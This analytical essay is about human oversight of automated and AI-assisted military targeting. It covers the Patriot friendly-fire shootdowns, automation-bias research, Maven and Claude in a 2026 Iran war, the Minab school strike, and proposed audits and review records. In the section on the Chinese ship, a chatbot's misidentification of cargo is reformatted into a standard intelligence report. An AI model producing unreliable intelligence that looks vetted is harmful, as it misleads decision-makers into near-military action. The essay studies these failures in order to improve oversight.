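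1. The Patriot's software compared the aircraft's flight with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria covered many missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them.
2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because a power failure had disabled its equipment without warning the crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used.
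3. The operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The rules of engagement allowed them to do so in self-defense.

The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognizing false alarms. They also had little other information, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio. FlightGlobal, drawing partly on a U.S. Central Command report, adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks.

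The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been a bad policy if the symbol had been right, and the crew had no good way to tell whether it was.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that operators across the force had learned to trust the largely automatic Patriot system. Its design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. They engaged all nine, and none caused damage.

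A very accurate system can still be dangerous when real targets are rare. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 flights. But they engaged only nine real missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. An operator who had heard only about the system's accuracy would have trusted it far too much at the moment of firing.

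### An order to get ready

The second shootdown is closer to a failure to follow intent. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that a person would get a second look before anything fired.

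Radar interference then produced a track for a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

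The director had the authority to prevent the shot and had not decided to fire, but did not have an accurate idea of how the system would act on the order. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A human crew would probably have understood "get ready" as different from "fire", but whether the Patriot treated them differently depended on how a switch was set. The extra safeguard therefore turned an ordinary preparatory order into an order to shoot.

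An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned the Army about its reliance on automatic mode in a 1992 working paper.

The Air Force then barred the Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the Patriots were out of use for the rest of the invasion. No more missiles came, which Hawley calls lucky.

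The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but it didn't lengthen the training much. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had already admitted that some of the operators' skills in following friendly and enemy aircraft had withered over 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. In 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found training inadequate for complex engagements.

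Hawley has become pessimistic about supervision in general. People are poor at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens, and when something does, they can't easily work out what is going on in the battle within a minute. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the rules require human control.

### Who trusts the machine too much

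Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could revise their answers, so the researchers could see whose advice changed their minds.

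People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected how people responded to advice.

The middle group, who know a little about AI, is the most worrying for an army, because a two-hour introduction to a new targeting program could turn a wary officer into an overconfident one. The experiment doesn't prove that it would, because Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign the source of the advice but not people's knowledge of AI. People who know a lot about AI may be careful for other reasons.

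The survey also asked members of the public to identify aircraft, and its results may not hold for serving officers, who are trained but also tired and under pressure to give a commander an answer. An army could run a more useful version with its own officers. Each would review a set of recommended strikes, one of which violated an order that had changed an hour before. Half would have one minute per target and half would have ten minutes. If 60 percent of the hurried officers and 80 percent of the others caught the bad strike, about 80 officers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

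Some of the recommendations should be correct but surprising, because people can also reject or misread a machine that is working properly. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kreps (2025) recounts in *AI on the Frontline* that investigators concluded the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

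### A thousand targets in a day

In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the U.S. military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

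The pace of operations is much better established than how the work is divided. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Identifying points of interest may not be very different from creating targets, since highlighting a building is a step toward making it a target.

How long could anyone have spent on each target? If one person had reviewed all 1,000 in turn without a break, the answer would be 86 seconds. But a headquarters has many reviewers. Assume that two people review each target separately, that each spends half of every shift on reviews, and that the work arrives evenly around the clock. If *n* reviewers are on duty at any time and the force approves *T* targets a day, each reviewer has

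360 × *n* / *T* minutes per target

| Tempo | 20 reviewers on duty | 50 on duty | 100 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 a day (the campaign's average number of strikes) | 21 minutes | 53 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 1,000 a day (the first day) | 7 minutes | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 5,000 a day (a rate that Project Maven says it has reached) | 1.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour (a stated goal for Maven) | 18 seconds | 45 seconds | 90 seconds |

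The number of reviewers is a guess, so the table can't show that review on the first day was too quick. Analysts had also prepared many of the targets long before the war, perhaps with great care, but reviewers still had to catch any later changes in the final check before launch. The bottom row is more troubling, because even 100 reviewers would have little chance to open the original images, let alone think about what the commander now wanted.

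Nobody outside the program knows how accurate Maven was during the war, and Kane and Chaudhry doubt that anyone inside it does. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures are old and cover labeling objects, not choosing targets, so they can't show how many strikes went wrong. They do suggest that a reviewer at the time had good reason to check the image.

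+972 Magazine made a more extreme claim about review time in Israel's war in Gaza. It reported that a system called Lavender marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at about 10 percent, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli army disputed this, saying that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the army is right, the 20 seconds may have been only one step in a longer process. Its records could show whether that was so, but they aren't public.

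### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. A U.N. mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. Most of the dead were children.

In March, The Washington Post (2026) relayed a report that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, perhaps because of outdated targeting data. The Pentagon has not published its findings. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the building as part of a military base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that data to create coordinates without checking whether it was current.

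An analyst had noted that the site was a school, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The note didn't reach the people who needed it because the military's systems weren't connected. Central Command had an optional vetting step that might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone started it.

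The most damaging allegation is that the software warned commanders and they went ahead anyway. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own target-development platform included repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

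The claims differ a good deal in how well anyone has supported them:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Strong: video, missile fragments and the reported preliminary inquiry. The administration has not formally accepted blame |
| Old intelligence made the school a target | Fairly strong: several newsrooms, citing officials. President Trump has called it "possible" |
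| Commanders bypassed warnings | CNN's unnamed sources; no published official finding |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's reporting, relayed by EconoTimes; no published official finding |
| Claude contributed to the mistake | Unknown |

The companies have said fairly little. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Keating reports that the company nevertheless upgraded Maven so that it reexamines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the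 final call, but that is an opinion and isn't evidence of how closely the human looked.

Central Command received an investigator's initial report in April. A U.S. official told CNN that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Trump has said he doesn't think there can be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still released no findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The article describes press reports that blame overreliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings.

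Kane and Chaudhry, who are otherwise harsh critics of the Pentagon's use of AI, think the evidence points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a single AI error. That seems right so far, but the AI may still have contributed, because a system that can rank 1,000 targets in a day leaves less time for someone to find the analyst's note.

The commander presumably wanted to hit a naval base, but the target list no longer served that aim because the facts had changed years earlier. Nothing suggests that anyone changed the operation's purpose that morning.

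### The ship and the chatbot

On September 18, CNN reported a case in which people did catch the error. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report had circulated that spring about a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept it. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

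Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes CNN's account of the near-intercept. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report. Officials stopped the operation after examining the underlying intelligence more closely.

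This account relies on four anonymous sources. One of them said the episode "almost started a war", which is a judgment about what China would have done. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's request for comment, and Central Command gave no immediate response, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither account names the chatbot, so there is no response from its developer to compare, and no official finding seems to be public.

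If the account is accurate, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers are more likely to doubt a raw chatbot answer than a report in the usual format, which looks as though an analyst has already checked it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

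The officials who caught the mistake went back to the evidence instead of rereading the report. They had time to do this because ships are slow and forces take time to reach them, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute. The episode is decent evidence that people can catch an AI's error when they have time and access to the original material, but it can't show how often they do, since errors that nobody catches may never be reported.

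### Buying time, and what it costs

In the Patriot cases, at Minab and with the ship, someone had the authority to intervene. Requiring a human in the loop guarantees that authority, but it doesn't give the person time, independent information or an understanding of the machine, which people in these cases lacked or didn't use. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

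The simplest remedy is to go slower, but this gives the enemy time to act. An enemy commander who survives the first hour may use the second to disperse missiles that later kill people.

The cost of delay differs greatly between targets, though. An extra check is worth making if

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *d* × *V*

Here *e* is the share of proposed targets that are wrong, *c* is the chance that the check catches a wrong target, and *H* is the harm of hitting a wrong target. *d* is the chance that the delay loses a good target, and *V* is the value of that target.

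Suppose, using invented numbers, that one target in 200 is wrong, a human supervisor's check catches 80 percent of these mistakes, a wrong strike does 100 times as much harm as a good strike does good, and waiting for the check loses 2 percent of the good targets. If a good strike does one unit of good, the check prevents 0.4 units of harm per target and loses about 0.02 units of good. The check would still be worthwhile if waiting lost ten times as many good targets.

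Delay is harder to justify against an incoming ballistic missile. Suppose that 2 in 11 engagements are mistakes, as in 2003, and that a delay catches half of them but also lets half of the real missiles through. If shooting down a friendly aircraft counts as 10 units of harm and letting a missile through counts as 30, the delay prevents about 0.9 units of harm per engagement and causes about 12, so nobody should wait in that case.

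Minab was much more like the first example. A building can't move, so the commander could have struck a base on the second day or left out any building whose file was years old. Supporters of a fast opening could answer that the plan depended on shock, and that dropping every doubtful target might have weakened it. The need for shock might justify some risk in striking a radar that protects the enemy's missiles, but it is a poor reason to rush a strike on a building that the commander could drop without affecting the rest of the attack.

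For very fast weapons, people have to prevent errors before the engagement begins. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the British inquiry thought the Patriot's criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. Neither measure would have used any of the one minute the crew had. The board also wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which is sensible when aircraft and missiles arrive together but won't help much when a missile is seconds away.

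### Checks that are independent

A second reviewer helps only if they can make different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors independently, together they catch 96 percent. But if both read the same summary, and the error lies in what it left out, the second adds almost nothing. Many people could have read the report on the Chinese ship without improving the chance of finding the mistake.

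At Minab, an independent check might have meant getting a new satellite image or asking an ally. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post that nobody had cross-checked this target with Israel's army. An army could also give one team the coordinates without the database's label and ask them what is there. This would take more analysts. Reviewing 1,000 targets twice, at 20 minutes per review, would take about 667 hours, or one day's work for 111 people who each review for six hours. Reviewing 5,000 targets in a day would take 556 people. A headquarters without enough analysts could have software do the first comparison. Davidovic has argued that live oversight of AI would itself need AI, but the second system would have to use different data to be of much use.

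A cheaper option is to have operators practice with false alarms, old orders and missing data mixed in at unpredictable times. But Hawley's pessimism about vigilance applies here too. If real errors are rare, even a well-trained reviewer will approve hundreds of good recommendations in a row and come to trust the system despite the training.

Better displays would help supervisors catch some mistakes. They could show the date of the newest evidence beside each target and the latest change to the order beside each plan. Kreps suggests standard confidence bands, under which a high-confidence identification could permit immediate action, a medium one would require human review, and a low one would require more information. This would make allied units more consistent, but it would also direct people's attention away from errors made with high confidence. The Tornado had met all the Patriot's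 criteria for a missile, and a database may wrongly list a school as a base with no sign of uncertainty.

If CNN's sources are right, a visible warning wasn't enough at Minab either. A stronger version would lock any target whose evidence was older than a set limit until a named officer recorded a reason for going ahead. Commanders in a hurry might enter "urgent" every time, but an investigator would still learn something from the repeated entries.

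### Records that would show real review

Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to carry its time, the version of the model, the thresholds it used and the evidence behind it. Investigators could then reconstruct the machine's part in a decision. To judge the human part, they would need a few more things:

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| When the reviewer opened the recommendation and when they approved it | Whether there was time to read it |
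| Which original images and reports the reviewer opened | Whether they looked beyond the machine's summary |
| Every warning that somebody overrode, with a name and a reason | Whether people noticed the danger and accepted it |
| Recommendations that reviewers changed or rejected | Whether approval was more than routine |
| Which version of the commander's order was in force at approval and at the strike | Whether the strike served a purpose that the commander had dropped |

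No single measure is enough to establish whether reviewers are checking the software's output. A reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A rejection rate near zero may mean that reviewers weren't checking, or that the software made very few errors.

An audit can distinguish between those two explanations. Suppose reviewers correctly reject 12 of 1,000 targets and approve the other 988. A separate team then examines 200 of the approved targets at random and finds two that should have been rejected. That suggests there are about ten bad targets among the 988, so the reviewers caught about 12 of 22, or 55 percent. With only two errors in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 25 percent to over 80 percent, so a real audit should examine more targets.

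An army could also plant known errors in the reviewers' queue during exercises and count how many they catch. Some should be wrong buildings, and others should be real enemy guns that a new order has put off limits. Doing this during a war would require a lock that makes it impossible to fire at the planted targets. The lock is needed because a Patriot director once wrongly thought that "ready" was a safe setting.

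Records are useful only to people who are allowed to read them. Cohen's sources say Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews about Minab while its commanders were still launching strikes. They also say the Pentagon had not, as of early July, asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the fuller review that normally follows a notable strike. The U.S. official says the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Even so, a commander choosing targets in May might have wanted to know in April how a school had ended up on the target list.
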